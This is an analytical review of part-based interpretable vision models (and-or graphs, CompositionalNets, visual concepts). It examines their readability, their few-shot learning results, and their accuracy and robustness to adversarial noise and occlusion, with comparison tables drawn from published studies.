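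ProtoPNet, a related model, shows how the hidden part can undermine the readable part. It classifies a photograph by comparing the CNN features of its patches with those of stored patches from training images. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) found in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* that specially designed noise, or the traces left by JPEG compression, could mislead these comparisons and produce incoherent decisions. They concluded that patches the network treats as similar may not look similar to a person. They did not test visual concepts or CompositionalNets, but both also depend on comparing CNN features with stored vectors.

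### Thousands of leaves for one head

The part graphs that Zhang and colleagues built in 2017 reach further down, into the last nine convolutional layers, but they are enormous. On average, a part has 3 templates, a template has 4,575.8 latent patterns, and a pattern has 136.4 CNN units to choose from. This gives

3 × 4,575.8 × 136.4 ≈ 1.87 million

links between patterns and units, although some lead to the same unit because the windows overlap. Parsing an image keeps one template and one unit for each of its patterns, which leaves about 4,600 leaves. The worked example of the sheep's head had three.

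Lipton notes that simulatability can refer to the size of the whole model or to the work needed for one decision. A large decision tree can be simulatable in the second sense, because a person only has to follow one path through it. An and-or graph lacks this advantage, because a reader needs the scores of all the children of an OR node to confirm that the selected child scored highest. At one second each, reading the 4,600 leaves would take about 76 minutes, and checking all the alternatives would take about 22 days without a break.

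Zhang and colleagues limited the number of patterns by removing near-duplicates and estimating how many to keep in each layer from how quickly the scores dropped going down the ranking. But they justified this estimate by the graph's reliable performance and did not set a limit that would suit a human reader.

The detector avoids this objection. Its parse trees have at most nine leaves on the 3 by 3 grid, and also on the 7 by 7 grid, where the rectangles have a minimum size. However, the trees are short partly because the backbone does so much of the computation before the graph begins. Starting the graph lower in the network would explain more of that computation, but there would be many more units to account for.

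### Who names the parts

*Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model as intrinsically interpretable when its explanation is inseparable from its computation. The scores in an and-or graph fit this description, but the names of visual concepts do not, because renaming the "wheel" concept "dinner plate" would leave every score and decision unchanged.

Topic models find groups of words that tend to occur together in documents. Researchers usually describe each group, or topic, by listing its top words, which Lipton classifies as post-hoc interpretation. By the same reasoning, naming a visual concept after its nearest patches is post-hoc too, even if the classifier built on it is not. *A constraints-based approach to fully interpretable neural networks for detecting learner behaviors* (2025) adopts a definition that separates evidence from interpretation.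 Under this definition, weights and other facts about a model's workings are evidence, which has no meaning until someone interprets it.

This doesn't make every name arbitrary. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2025) sets out when a translation between a model's vocabulary and a person's is sound. It defines a concept as a set of descriptions paired with exactly the objects that satisfy them. Translating "red" into the Latin "rubrum" is sound because both words apply to the same objects, but translating it into "unum" ("one") is not.

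On this account, "wheel" is the right name for a visual concept only if the concept fires on wheels and on nothing else. Looking at the nearest patches tests only a small part of this. Suppose a concept fires at 1,000 positions and a researcher looks at the 20 nearest patches, all of which show wheels. The other 980 could include 300 dinner plates. The researcher also would not see the wheels on which the concept failed to fire. Because several concepts often respond to different regions of the same wheel, a narrower name, such as "top of a wheel", may be more accurate for any one of them.

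The objection applies to the latent patterns in the lower part of the mined graph. It applies less strongly to the top, because a person drew boxes around heads and the program learned to find what was in them. For the detector, it is unclear whether there is anything to name. Wu's detector uses the same grammar as Song and colleagues' and-or graph, which Kortylewski and colleagues consider hard to interpret, so the people who build these models disagree about whether such trees mean anything to a person.

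### What interpretability by design should require

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues against using a second model to explain an opaque one for decisions about matters like bail or medical treatment. If the explanation matched the original model perfectly, people could use it instead of the original; otherwise, it is wrong in some cases. Even a second model that gives the same answers may reach them differently. For example, a model that uses race could imitate one that uses age and criminal history, because the three are correlated.

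Rudin instead proposes using models that people can read directly. She expects that accurate ones often exist, because many different models usually perform about equally well on a limited set of data, and some of these are likely to be simple. In one of her examples, three rules about age, sex and past offences predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a commercial system that uses more than 130 factors.

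By this argument, CompositionalNets and the 2017 detector are better than and-or rules fitted to a trained network's outputs, which Rudin would call a summary of predictions. But both models lack other things she asks for. She notes that people can handle only seven items at once, give or take two, and a CompositionalNet adds up scores at far more positions than that. She also wants designers to work with domain experts to define interpretability for a particular task, but the designers of these models mostly relied on general definitions and benchmark photographs.

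Rudin's standard does not settle the objection about the backbone. Her example from computer vision is ProtoPNet, the network that Hoffmann and colleagues later misled. She calls its explanations "the actual computations of the model", which is true of the weighted similarities it adds up, but not of the CNN that produces them. *Bridging the Gap in XAI* (2025) recommends questioning any claim that a model explains itself. It cites attention weights, which record how much a network draws on each part of its input and which researchers had used as explanations, but later studies criticised them as unfaithful.

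Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, try to turn such demands into conditions that researchers can test:

1. The user can correctly predict the model's outputs.
2. The model keeps only the information it needs for the task.
3. Its concepts mean what the user means by them.
4. Its structure is of a kind the user can reason about.

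Nobody can check the first condition on every image, since even a 10 by 10 grid of black and white pixels can form 2¹⁰⁰ different images. The second and third conditions make the problem smaller by letting the user reason about a short list of concepts instead of pixels. The 2017 detector satisfies the fourth condition for anyone comfortable with sums and maximums, but the 2019 version does not, because it uses a small opaque network to select which rectangles to keep. The third condition is a problem for all the models, since nothing in their training ties the lowest-level parts to a person's vocabulary.

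Some researchers doubt that interpretability can have a general definition. Barbiero and colleagues cite Murphy's view that there will never be a universal mathematical definition, because interpretability depends on the user and the task. They reply that three of their four conditions refer to a particular user. Barbiero later reported in *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) that language models designed on these principles performed as well as opaque ones. If the same holds for vision, designers cannot defend an unreadable component by saying that accuracy requires it.

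Wu and colleagues had no comparable test in 2017. They admitted that interpretability was difficult to measure, "especially in a quantitative way", and their evidence was a set of pictures, with one randomly chosen example from each of 20 categories. Wan and colleagues list the lack of a common measure among the problems on which earlier surveys of the field agree.

### The builders' replies

The builders can answer that a partly readable model is still useful. Kortylewski and colleagues say that explanations can help people understand a model's failures, and their group's remedy for the false alarms in empty sky supports this, because it did not require understanding the backbone. But this kind of repair works only for failures that the readable part can explain. If the backbone produces nearly the same features for plates and wheels, a user may see that the model scored a plate as a wheel,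 but the graph will not show why.

Barbiero and colleagues' 2025 paper also supports the builders in treating interpretability as a matter of degree. It calls a model partially interpretable if a user can predict its output for some inputs, whereas the builders mean that the last few steps are readable for every input. The paper's term "conditionally interpretable" fits better. An output is conditionally interpretable given some intermediate values if the rest of the input adds nothing once someone knows those values. The bicycle's score is conditionally interpretable given the scores and positions of its parts. This is a more modest claim than calling the whole model interpretable, and the builders can defend it.

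A program can summarise a large graph. Zhang and colleagues added up the selected units across channels to make a heat map, and used the latent patterns to reconstruct a picture of the part, such as a dog's head. Both are easy to take in, but the heat map shows where the units are, not what each contributed to the score. Rudin makes a similar complaint about heat maps in general, with an example in which the maps for "Siberian husky" and "flute" look almost the same. The reconstruction requires an additional method, which can introduce its own errors.

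Rudin accepts that a large model can give small explanations, provided they are accurate. For a part graph, a program could list the ten most important leaves and report how much of the score they account for. If all 4,600 leaves contributed equally, those ten would account for about 0.2% of the score. A short list would be a good summary only if a few leaves dominated the score.

The people who build these models answer the naming objection by saying that labels are expensive. A concept bottleneck model avoids the objection by learning to predict concepts that people have chosen, such as "has wheels", and basing its decision on them, but it usually needs training images labelled with those concepts. CompositionalNets and the mined part graphs need few part labels or none, so they can be built where nobody would pay for full annotation. Some of the cost is only postponed, because anyone who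 wants to check that an unlabelled concept means "wheel" still needs images in which people have marked the wheels.

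## Can these models learn from a few examples?

A part model that needed very few labels would be useful even if people could understand only some of its workings. In 2017, two groups reported programs that learned from a few examples. Yuille's group taught a program new categories from one or five images per category, and its results came close to the best published. Zhu's group taught a program to find an animal's head from three labelled heads, and it did better on average than the other methods the group tested. It is less clear whether the parts account for these results, because both programs also relied on a well-trained network.

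### New categories from one or five images

Deng, Liu and colleagues (2017) used a common benchmark called Mini-ImageNet in *Few-shot Learning by Exploiting Visual Concepts within CNNs*, another version of the paper on their dictionary. The benchmark has 100 ImageNet categories with 600 small images each. Researchers train on 64 categories, tune settings on 16 and test on the remaining 20. In each trial, the program gets one or five labelled images from each of five test categories, then classifies 15 more images from each.

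The team trained VGG-13, a slightly shallower relative of VGG-16, and clustered the features from its third pooling layer into 200 visual concepts. They then tested both their nearest-neighbour classifier, which finds the most similar training example, and their likelihood model, which combines a category's examples. As a baseline, they ran a nearest-neighbour search on the raw features. They also quoted the published results of MAML, a method that trains a network to adapt to a new task in a few steps. The PASCAL3D+ test had 12 categories, so guessing would be right about 8% of the time.

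| Method | Mini-ImageNet, 1 example | Mini-ImageNet, 5 examples | PASCAL3D+, 1 example | PASCAL3D+, 5 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw features, nearest neighbour | 43.38% | 55.33% | 36.12% | 52.30% |
| Visual concepts, nearest neighbour | 46.39% | 58.84% | 42.36% | 59.47% |
| Visual concepts, likelihood model | 45.61% | 63.07% | 40.02% | 66.00% |
| MAML | 48.70% | 63.11% | – | – |

The raw-feature baseline uses the same trained network, layer and labelled images, so the visual concepts must have done better because of what the program does with the features afterwards.

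The nearest-neighbour classifier for visual concepts uses the dictionary, but it also tolerates small shifts in position. The likelihood model goes further and merges the five examples of a category into one description, while a nearest-neighbour search compares them one at a time. On Mini-ImageNet with five examples, switching from raw features to concepts added 3.5 percentage points, and switching from nearest neighbour to the likelihood model added another 4.2. With one example there is nothing to merge, and the likelihood model did slightly worse than nearest neighbour on both datasets. Much of its advantage with five examples may therefore come from merging them.

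Deng and colleagues had no baseline that merged raw features, but they tried an exemplar support vector machine on PASCAL3D+, which trains a separate classifier for each example. It scored 32.66% and 52.46%.

The near tie with MAML is harder to interpret because MAML's figures came from a network with four small convolutional layers, while the VGG-13 features had passed through six larger ones. The team also trained VGG-13 on the 16 validation categories, not just the 64 training categories. Neither difference affects the comparison with raw features, because both methods used the same trained network.

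A third uncertainty, which affects both comparisons, is which images the concepts came from. Deng and colleagues write only that they extracted them from "the current testing pool". At this layer, each image yields about 100 feature vectors. If the pool held only the labelled images, a trial with one example per category would supply about 500 vectors for 200 concepts, or 2.5 per concept. If it also held the 75 images to be sorted, there would be about 8,000 vectors. The program would then have adapted its dictionary to the test images, though without using their labels, which the raw-feature baseline could not do.

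The team also stressed their method's flexibility, because many few-shot methods of the time had to be trained for a fixed number of categories and examples. With the same network, the likelihood model scored 52.41% on six categories with three examples each, against 44.25% for raw features, and 47.37% on eight categories with four examples each, against 43.30%. However, a program can get the same flexibility without visual concepts by keeping the network fixed and fitting an ordinary classifier to its features for each new task.

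### How far a good embedding goes

Tian, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking Few-Shot Image Classification*, tested that simpler approach. They trained ResNet-12, a 12-layer network, to tell all 64 training categories apart, then froze it. They used the output just before its last layer as an embedding, a list of numbers that describes the whole image. For each trial, they fitted logistic regression, a linear classifier, to the embeddings of the labelled images.

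This method scored 62.02% with one example and 79.64% with five. The team then used self-distillation, training a second network of the same design both to match the first one's category probabilities and to predict the correct labels. This raised the scores to 64.82% and 82.14%, above all the specialised few-shot methods in their comparison.

ResNet-12 is a stronger network than VGG-13, so these figures alone do not show that visual concepts are unhelpful. But Tian and colleagues also tried a network with only four convolutional layers, which reached 55.25% and 71.56%, both more than eight points above the best visual-concept results.

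Their other tests help gauge the uncertainties in the 2017 comparison. Adding the validation categories to ResNet-12's training, without distillation, raised its scores by 1.6 and 1.2 points, enough to matter when two methods are nearly tied. The choice of classifier mattered much more. With five examples and the same embeddings, replacing nearest neighbour with logistic regression raised accuracy from 69.96% to 78.31%. This 8.4-point gain is larger than the 7.7-point gap between the likelihood model and raw features in Deng and colleagues' test. The two gains are not directly comparable because the networks differed, but a better way of combining examples can evidently produce a gain of this size without a dictionary of parts.

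With one example, logistic regression added only 2.5 points, which Tian and colleagues attribute to the scale of the features. After they divided every embedding by its length, the two classifiers performed about equally well with one example, but logistic regression was still clearly better with five. The visual-concept classifiers show a similar pattern.

The embeddings also worked on less familiar images. Meta-Dataset is a group of ten test collections that includes birds, fungi, traffic signs and handwritten characters. A network trained only on ImageNet photographs averaged 68.0% on it with logistic regression, compared with 60.9% for the best earlier result on each collection.

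These results concern only whether extracting parts and classifying with them improves accuracy from a few examples. An embedding may still contain parts: a network that separates 64 categories well may do so by detecting wheels and heads, as Yuille's group believes.

### Sharing parts between categories

In *CORL* (He, Kortylewski and Yuille, 2021), Yuille's group tried again with a stronger network, building a model on ResNet-12 that reuses both parts and their layouts. They reasoned that a program that can already recognize horses should need few pictures to learn to recognize donkeys, because the two animals have similar parts in similar places.

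The model has a dictionary of 512 components, which are much like visual concepts, and a second dictionary of 2,048 typical layouts. For each component, the model maps how well every position in the image matches it. It then finds the stored layout most similar to this map and multiplies the two, which strengthens matches in familiar places. It then gives more weight to the components that matter most for telling the categories apart. Both dictionaries stay fixed for new categories. As in Tian and colleagues' method, the model only has to fit a logistic regression to the few labelled images.

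On Mini-ImageNet, CORL scored 65.74% with one example and 83.03% with five, both about 0.9 points above the distilled embedding. The 95% confidence intervals overlap with one example. On tieredImageNet, the gains were 2.3 points with one example and 0.7 with five. That benchmark is larger and keeps related categories together, so its test categories are less like its training ones. He and colleagues describe their results as comparable to other recent methods, some of which scored higher on Mini-ImageNet.

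They also built the model up in stages, which gives a better idea of where its accuracy comes from:

| Version of CORL | 1 example | 5 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Components only | 61.42% | 77.43% |
| + typical layouts | 61.71% | 78.65% |
| + weighting of components | 62.03% | 79.44% |
| + loss that pulls components towards real features | 64.24% | 81.74% |
| + loss that keeps the layouts distinct | 65.74% | 83.03% |

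The version with only components did slightly worse than Tian and colleagues' plain embedding without distillation. Adding layouts and weights made the two roughly equal. Most of the remaining gain came from the two extra training losses, especially the one that pulls components and feature vectors together.

This could be evidence that the parts help, since He and colleagues found that this loss also made the components' image patches more meaningful. But training adjusts the network along with the dictionary, so the loss may just have produced better features. The final classifier also receives the average of the raw feature map. The team did not test that average alone, so their results do not separate the contribution of the parts from that of better features.

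He and colleagues report that their method, CORL, helped less when the new categories differed more from the training ones. On FC100, a benchmark with such a gap, CORL beat the distilled embedding by only 0.2 and 0.4 points. The larger gain on tieredImageNet does not fit this pattern well. Still, such a limit would make sense, because a dictionary learned from animals is of little use for recognising furniture.

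### When people supply the parts

Another way to test the value of parts is to have people mark them. Cao, Brbić and Leskovec (2020), in *Concept Learners for Few-Shot Learning*, did this with a method called COMET. It extends the prototypical network, a few-shot method that averages the embeddings of a category's labelled images into a prototype and assigns a new image to the category with the nearest prototype. COMET makes a separate prototype for each part and adds up the distances:

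P(category k) ∝ exp(−Σ distance between the image's part j and category k's prototype for part j),

where the sum runs over the parts. Suppose a bird's beak is at a distance of 1 from the raven prototype and 3 from the crow prototype, while its wing is at distances of 2 and 1. The totals are 3 for the raven and 4 for the crow, so COMET gives the raven a probability of e⁻³ / (e⁻³ + e⁻⁴), or 73%. A user can see that the beak decided the matter.

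The team tested COMET on CUB, a collection of bird photographs in which people have marked the positions of 15 parts. In another test, they replaced those positions with ones a program had found without labels. Because COMET combines many comparisons, they also tested an ensemble of prototypical networks that combined several predictions but used no parts.

| Method on CUB, five categories | 1 example | 5 examples |
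|---|---|---|
| One prototypical network | 57.1% | 76.1% |
| Ensemble without parts | 64.0% | 82.3% |
| COMET, parts found automatically | 64.8% | 82.0% |
| COMET, parts marked by people | 67.9% | 85.3% |

COMET looks like strong evidence for parts when compared with a single prototypical network. Compared with the ensemble, parts marked by people added 3.9 and 3.0 points, but parts found automatically made almost no difference. The markings also give COMET a good deal of extra information, because it uses them to crop each part from both the labelled examples and the image it has to classify. "One example" therefore means one species label per category, plus up to 15 part positions on every image.

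Cao and colleagues also applied COMET to the classification of cells, where a "concept" is a group of genes with a shared function. When they formed groups of genes at random and kept those most useful on validation data, accuracy was only 2% lower than with groups defined by biologists. With one example, COMET was still about ten points ahead of the ensemble. Dividing the input into groups therefore helped even when the groups were not chosen for their biological meaning. Cao and colleagues read the result as evidence that COMET works with automatically extracted concepts. It also suggests that a gain in accuracy is poor evidence that a model's concepts match human ones.

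Labeling whole categories takes less work than marking part positions on every image. In *Learning Compositional Representations for Few-Shot Recognition*, Tokmakov, Wang and Hebert (2018) described each category by its visible parts and by abstract properties such as symmetry. They trained the network so that its features could be divided among these attributes, and found that it then needed fewer examples to learn new categories. *Concept Discovery for Fast Adapatation* (2023) describes a successor to COMET that doesn't need people to define the concepts. The model learns to assign each input feature to a concept, then encodes each concept separately.

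### Finding a head from three labels

Zhu's group aimed instead to find a named part of an animal rather than identify the animal. Zhang and colleagues compared their mined and-or graphs with Fast R-CNN, a standard object detector of the time, on six kinds of animal from PASCAL VOC. They counted a result as correct if the predicted centre of the head fell inside the true box around the head. They also applied a stricter test, which required the overlap between the predicted and true boxes to be at least half of the total area the two boxes covered.

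| Labelled heads | Test | And-or graph | Fast R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Centre | 73.0% | 32.7% |
| 12 | Centre | 75.1% | 54.5% |
| 3 | Box overlap | 29.2% | 15.5% |
| 12 | Box overlap | 34.6% | 31.3% |

With three labels, the graph was far better at finding the centre of a part. In the published abstract, Zhang and colleagues report improving the prediction of part centres by about 13% to 107%. These gains are relative, and the largest matches the rise from 35.3%, the best score for heads by any other method, to 73.0%.

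The advantage shrinks under the overlap test, and with 12 labels it nearly disappears. The test puts the graph at a disadvantage, because the graph gives every head of the same template a box of the same size, while Fast R-CNN learns to adjust its boxes. Zhang and colleagues argue that the centre is the fairer measure, since many parts have no clear outline. This is reasonable for a robot that only needs a location to reach for, but less so for a task that needs the part's extent.

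"Three-shot" refers only to the part labels. The team started with a VGG-16 trained on 1.3 million labelled ImageNet photographs, then tuned it on images of the animal in question. They tuned Fast R-CNN similarly, so the tuning does not explain the difference between the two, but neither program learned about heads from three pictures alone.

The team also used the true boxes to crop every test image to the animal. Cropping limits where a head can appear, which helps the graph because it relies heavily on the usual positions of parts. Torsos are even easier to locate because they fill much of the cropped image, so always guessing the centre might often be right. With three labels, the graph located 87.7% of torso centres, against 66.9% for Fast R-CNN. A baseline that guessed the average position would have shown how much of this accuracy came from the cropping.

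The mining procedure may have used test images to choose the graph's patterns, because it uses unlabelled images and the team tested on all the images they had not labelled. Deng and colleagues' experiment has a similar uncertainty.

Fast R-CNN is a weak baseline when labels are scarce, because it has to adjust a large network to a few boxes. The team therefore included simpler methods that kept the tuned network fixed. On CUB, they measured the distance between the predicted and true centres as a share of the object's diagonal. With three labelled heads, the graph's average error was 0.112, compared with 0.312 for a linear classifier on features from near the network's output. This is better evidence for the graph than the Fast R-CNN comparison, since both methods used the same network. However, the graph uses nine convolutional layers, which keep more detail about position than the classifier's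 features do. Nobody tested a simple template on those same layers, so the advantage could come from the layers, the graph or both.

### Fewer labels, more questions

The question-answering version of the method lets the program choose which images a person labels. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *Mining Object Parts from CNNs via Active Question-Answering*, report that it matched or beat Fast R-CNN with a sixth to a third of the part labels. The longer 2018 paper by Zhang and colleagues gives the errors for the PASCAL animals, again as a share of the object's diagonal:

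| Part | Graph, 10 labels | Fast R-CNN, 10 labels | Fast R-CNN, 30 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 0.148 | 0.232 | 0.161 |
| Neck | 0.152 | 0.309 | 0.244 |
| Nose, muzzle or beak | 0.164 | 0.379 | 0.297 |

By this measure, the graph did better with 10 labels than the detector did with 30, particularly for small parts and parts without clear edges. But across 30 kinds of animal from ImageNet, the graph's average error for heads with 10 labels was 0.113, slightly higher than the detector's 0.105 with 30.

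The saving in labels is smaller under the overlap test, for which the team used Fast R-CNN to refine the graph's boxes. On PASCAL, the combination needed 20 labels to beat the detector with 30, scoring 47.2% against 45.7%. On the ImageNet animals, the combination with 20 labels scored 64.9%, below the detector's 68.6% with 30. When both had 30 labels, the combination led by 4.8 points on PASCAL and 2.5 on ImageNet. The claim that 11 labels beat 60 is less certain than these figures, because Zhang and colleagues attribute it to PASCAL in their introduction and to ImageNet in their conclusion.

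The team's clearest comparison is between two versions of the graph on CUB. The error was 0.108 with 20 randomly chosen labels and 0.043 with 20 labels chosen through questions. Both versions used the same kind of graph on the same kind of network, so the gain came from asking about the right images and adding templates where they were needed. Collecting those 20 labels took 112 questions, and the other 92 answers also took a person's time, although answering is quicker than drawing a box. A program could also choose questions for an ordinary detector, for example by asking about the images where the detector is least confident, but the team did not test this.

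### Testing the parts separately from the features

All of these networks learned from far smaller datasets than the models that researchers now use as backbones. Mini-ImageNet is a poor test for the newer models because its "new" categories are ordinary ImageNet categories. A model such as CLIP, which learns from captioned pictures, has probably seen many examples of these categories along with their names. A high score would then reflect that earlier training rather than an ability to learn a category from a single picture. The experiments described here also don't show whether visual concepts or and-or graphs add anything to the features of such a model.

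A decisive test would use one frozen backbone and categories absent from its training data. Researchers would encode the same few images in four ways: as a single embedding, as the raw feature map, as visual concepts, and with a dictionary of the same size made from random directions. They would give all four encodings the same choice of classifiers, including one that merges examples, and give those that keep positions the same tolerance for small shifts. They would either build every dictionary from the labelled images alone or give every method the same unlabelled images. For part localisation, the equivalent test would compare the and-or graph with a simple template on the same convolutional layers and with a program that always guesses the part's average position. It would also count every label and answer that a person supplied.

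If visual concepts beat the raw features but not the random dictionary, the benefit would come from simplifying the features, as with COMET's random groups of genes. If they beat both, and their lead was largest with one or two examples per category, that would be good evidence that reusing parts helps a program learn.

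## What the structure does to accuracy and robustness

Researchers often expect a readable model to be less accurate than an opaque one. In 2020, Kortylewski and colleagues wrote that interpretable models usually performed worse than ordinary CNNs or worked only in narrow domains. People who build part models have responded with claims that their structure reduces accuracy little or not at all, and that it makes a network more robust, meaning that its accuracy drops less when an image differs from the training images, for example because something hides part of the object.

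### Accuracy on ordinary images

Wu and colleagues compared their 2017 and-or detector with R-FCN, the version of R-CNN they had modified. On PASCAL VOC 2012, the and-or detector's average precision was 78.4%, against 78.3% for R-FCN. It was ahead in 9 of the 20 categories, behind in 10 and level in one. On VOC 2007, 18 versions of the and-or detector scored between 80.2% and 82.1%, against 82.0% for R-FCN. Sixteen scored below R-FCN, although nine of the 18 lacked R-FCN's ability to shift parts slightly.

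A large loss of accuracy would have been surprising, because R-FCN's fixed grid is one of the layouts that the graph can produce. The graph did make detection slower with the two larger grids. R-FCN took about 0.36 seconds per image, and the detector took 0.25 seconds with a 3 by 3 grid, 1.3 with 5 by 5 and 0.78 with 7 by 7. The 5 by 5 grid was probably the slowest because it allowed parts of a single cell, which gave the program more rectangles to score. The team had not optimised the code, so a better implementation might narrow the gap.

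AOGNets did better than match their rivals. On ImageNet, Li and colleagues measured how often a network's top answer among 1,000 categories was wrong:

| Network | Weights | Error |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 44.5 million | 23.6% |
| ResNeXt-50 | 25.0 million | 22.2% |
| AOGNet, small | 11.9 million | 22.28% |
| DPN-98 | 61.6 million | 20.15% |
| AOGNet, medium | 40.3 million | 19.82% |
| AOGNet, large | 60.7 million | 19.34% |

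Li and colleagues credit the grammar for the lead, because each node applies the same operations as a ResNet block. But their robustness test suggests that part of the lead had another cause. The copy of ResNet-101 in that test had an error of 22.63% on unaltered images, about a percentage point lower than the figure in the table. The small AOGNet beat this copy by only 0.35 percentage points, and a copy of the larger ResNet-152 beat the small AOGNet by 0.59. That is still a good result for a network with about a quarter of ResNet-101's weights. The medium AOGNet also beat ResNet-101 as the backbone of a detector on MS-COCO, a benchmark of everyday scenes, by 41.4% to 39.2%.

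These results show that the grammar is a good way to wire a network. They provide little evidence about how much accuracy is lost by making a network readable, because a user cannot get a parse tree from an AOGNet. The detector does produce a parse tree, and its accuracy was roughly the same as the baseline's.

### A one-step attack

An adversarial attack changes an image slightly in order to make a network misclassify it. Li and colleagues used the fast gradient sign method, which computes

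altered image = image + ε · sign(gradient of the error).

The gradient shows, for each pixel, whether making it brighter or darker would increase the network's error. The program then changes every pixel's brightness by the same amount, ε, in the direction that increases the error.

| Network | No attack | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 78.31% | 16.3% | 0.85% |
| DenseNet-161 | 77.65% | 13.0% | 2.1% |
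| AOGNet, small | 77.72% | 18.1% | 1.4% |
| AOGNet, medium | 80.18% | 28.3% | 2.2% |

The medium AOGNet leads ResNet-152 by 12 points at the lower strength, but this lead nearly disappears at the higher strength, where every network fails on almost all images.

Even the larger lead is weak evidence of robustness, because the attack takes only one step. The gradient describes how the error responds to very small changes. If the error rises for a short distance and then falls, one long step can overshoot the peak. Stronger attacks take many short steps and recompute the gradient after each one, so they can find harmful changes that a single step misses.

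Differences in robustness that seem to come from structure can also come from training. *In Context Learning with Vision Transformers* (2025) describes a 2021 study in which Bai and colleagues compared transformers with CNNs. Earlier work had suggested that transformers resisted attacks better, but the advantage disappeared when Bai's team trained both types the same way and used stronger attacks. Li and colleagues called their own test "a simple experiment" and left other attacks to future work.

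### Partly hidden objects

The case for robustness is much stronger for CompositionalNets, which explicitly model whatever covers an object. Kortylewski and colleagues trained them on photographs of unobstructed vehicles from PASCAL3D+, then covered parts of the test vehicles with plain, noisy or textured boxes, or with objects cut from other photographs. Averaged over all conditions, a CompositionalNet scored 94.1%, while ResNeXt, the refinement of ResNet used as its backbone, scored 83.4% with its usual classifier. Both scored 99.7% on fully visible vehicles. When cut-out objects hid 60% to 80% of the vehicle, the CompositionalNet scored 83.3% and ResNeXt scored 55.9%.

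A rival called TDAPNet, which uses an attention mechanism to suppress features from covered regions, came close with 92.8%. It did less well on real obstructions. For that test, the team sorted vehicles from MS-COCO by how much of each one was visible, and trained the networks in three ways:

| Training images | ResNeXt, average | CompositionalNet, average | ResNeXt, 60–80% hidden | CompositionalNet, 60–80% hidden |
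|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL3D+, unobstructed | 87.7% | 93.5% | 75.3% | 87.7% |
| MS-COCO, unobstructed | 88.5% | 94.8% | 73.9% | 91.8% |
| MS-COCO, with artificial occluders added | 94.1% | 95.0% | 89.0% | 91.8% |

With unobstructed MS-COCO training images, the CompositionalNet led by 6.3 points, and TDAPNet scored 86.5%. Adding artificial occluders to the training images cut the lead over ResNeXt to 0.9 points. The most heavily occluded group has only 73 test images, so scores of 91.8% and 89.0% are 67 and 65 correct answers. The averages give each level of occlusion equal weight, although nearly two-thirds of the test vehicles are fully visible. If every image counted equally, both networks would score about 97.5%.

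An ordinary network can therefore learn most of this robustness from examples. But the CompositionalNet needs no examples of covered vehicles, which is useful when nobody can predict what will cover them. Trained only on unobstructed PASCAL3D+ images, it came within 0.6 points of a ResNeXt trained on MS-COCO images with added occluders, a training set five times the size of the original.

The advantage shrank when the team moved from vehicles to a wider range of ImageNet categories. Here the ordinary ResNeXt trained with CutOut, a technique that blanks out patches of the training images:

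| Categories | ResNeXt, fully visible | CompositionalNet, fully visible | ResNeXt, 60–80% hidden | CompositionalNet, 60–80% hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 98.6% | 97.2% | 20.7% | 29.1% |
| 50 | 97.7% | 95.4% | 13.5% | 21.2% |
| 100 | 97.1% | 94.2% | 10.5% | 16.0% |

As the number of categories rose, the loss in accuracy on visible objects grew from 1.4 to 2.9 points, while the gain on heavily hidden ones fell from 8.4 to 5.5. Both networks failed on most of the heavily hidden objects. The team considers the results promising for a model developed mainly for vehicles, and expects it to improve with better handling of flexible objects such as animals. Four fixed layouts per class may be enough for a bus but not for a cat, which can curl up or stretch out.

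Finding a partly hidden object in a whole scene is harder than classifying a cropped one. On MS-COCO vehicles, a CompositionalNet detector averaged 72.4%, while Faster R-CNN, a standard detector, averaged 61.2% when trained with artificial occluders. The gain depended on how the detector chose its boxes. Faster R-CNN's box proposals tend to enclose only the visible part of an object, so the box is not centred on the whole object. With these proposals, the CompositionalNet's parts were misaligned and it scored only 48.4%. The team solved this by letting the visible parts vote for the corners of the box as well as its centre. On unobstructed scenes in the PASCAL3D+ detection test, however, the CompositionalNet scored 92.6%, below Faster R-CNN's 98.0%.

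### Why the architecture is not enough

Kortylewski and colleagues also trained the same CompositionalNet with different combinations of losses. Two of these losses, the concept loss and the parts loss, keep the model generative.

| Training of the CompositionalNet | Average | Fully visible | 60–80% hidden by noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering only, no further training | 87.0% | 98.1% | 77.2% |
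| Classification loss only | 84.4% | 99.5% | 59.0% |
| Classification + parts loss | 90.1% | 99.6% | 75.3% |
| Classification + concept loss | 93.0% | 99.9% | 78.4% |
| All three losses | 94.1% | 99.7% | 83.8% |

Training with the classification loss alone made the network better at recognising visible vehicles but much worse at recognising hidden ones. Its average accuracy fell to 84.4%, only a point above the ordinary ResNeXt, although it had the same poses, concepts and occluder models as before.

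The likely reason is that, without the generative losses, the weights drift away from features that several classes share, and the program then mistakes visible parts for occluders. The and-or graph has the same structure, but its scores no longer measure what the diagram implies. Copying the architecture without the losses is therefore unlikely to reproduce the robustness.

Better occlusion maps did not always mean better classification, either. CompositionalNets built on VGG-16 generally located occluders more accurately than those built on ResNeXt. But when both used the backbone's last layer, the ResNeXt version was more than 10 points better at classifying vehicles mostly hidden by cut-out objects. A VGG-16 version built on an earlier layer did better than both on those images but had a lower average over all conditions than the ResNeXt version. Kortylewski and colleagues suggest that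 ResNeXt's features change little when part of the object is covered, which helps classification but makes covered and visible regions harder to tell apart. If so, some of the most accurate version's robustness comes from the opaque backbone, and the occlusion map does not explain that part.

### Readable classifiers on modern features

Researchers now usually build interpretable classifiers on large pretrained models such as CLIP. The natural comparison is a linear probe, an ordinary linear classifier fitted to the same frozen features. Because the features are the same, the difference in accuracy measures how much the interpretable stage loses.

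The loss of accuracy on this test has become small. *Concepts from Representations* (Gong, Zhang and Dou, 2026) describes a concept bottleneck model called PCBM-ReD. A sparse autoencoder finds recurring patterns in CLIP's image vectors, and language models describe them in words and filter out unsuitable ones. PCBM-ReD then rebuilds each image vector as a weighted sum of a few concept vectors, discards the remainder, and passes the sum to a linear classifier.

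| Dataset | Linear probe | PCBM-ReD |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 83.90% | 84.48% |
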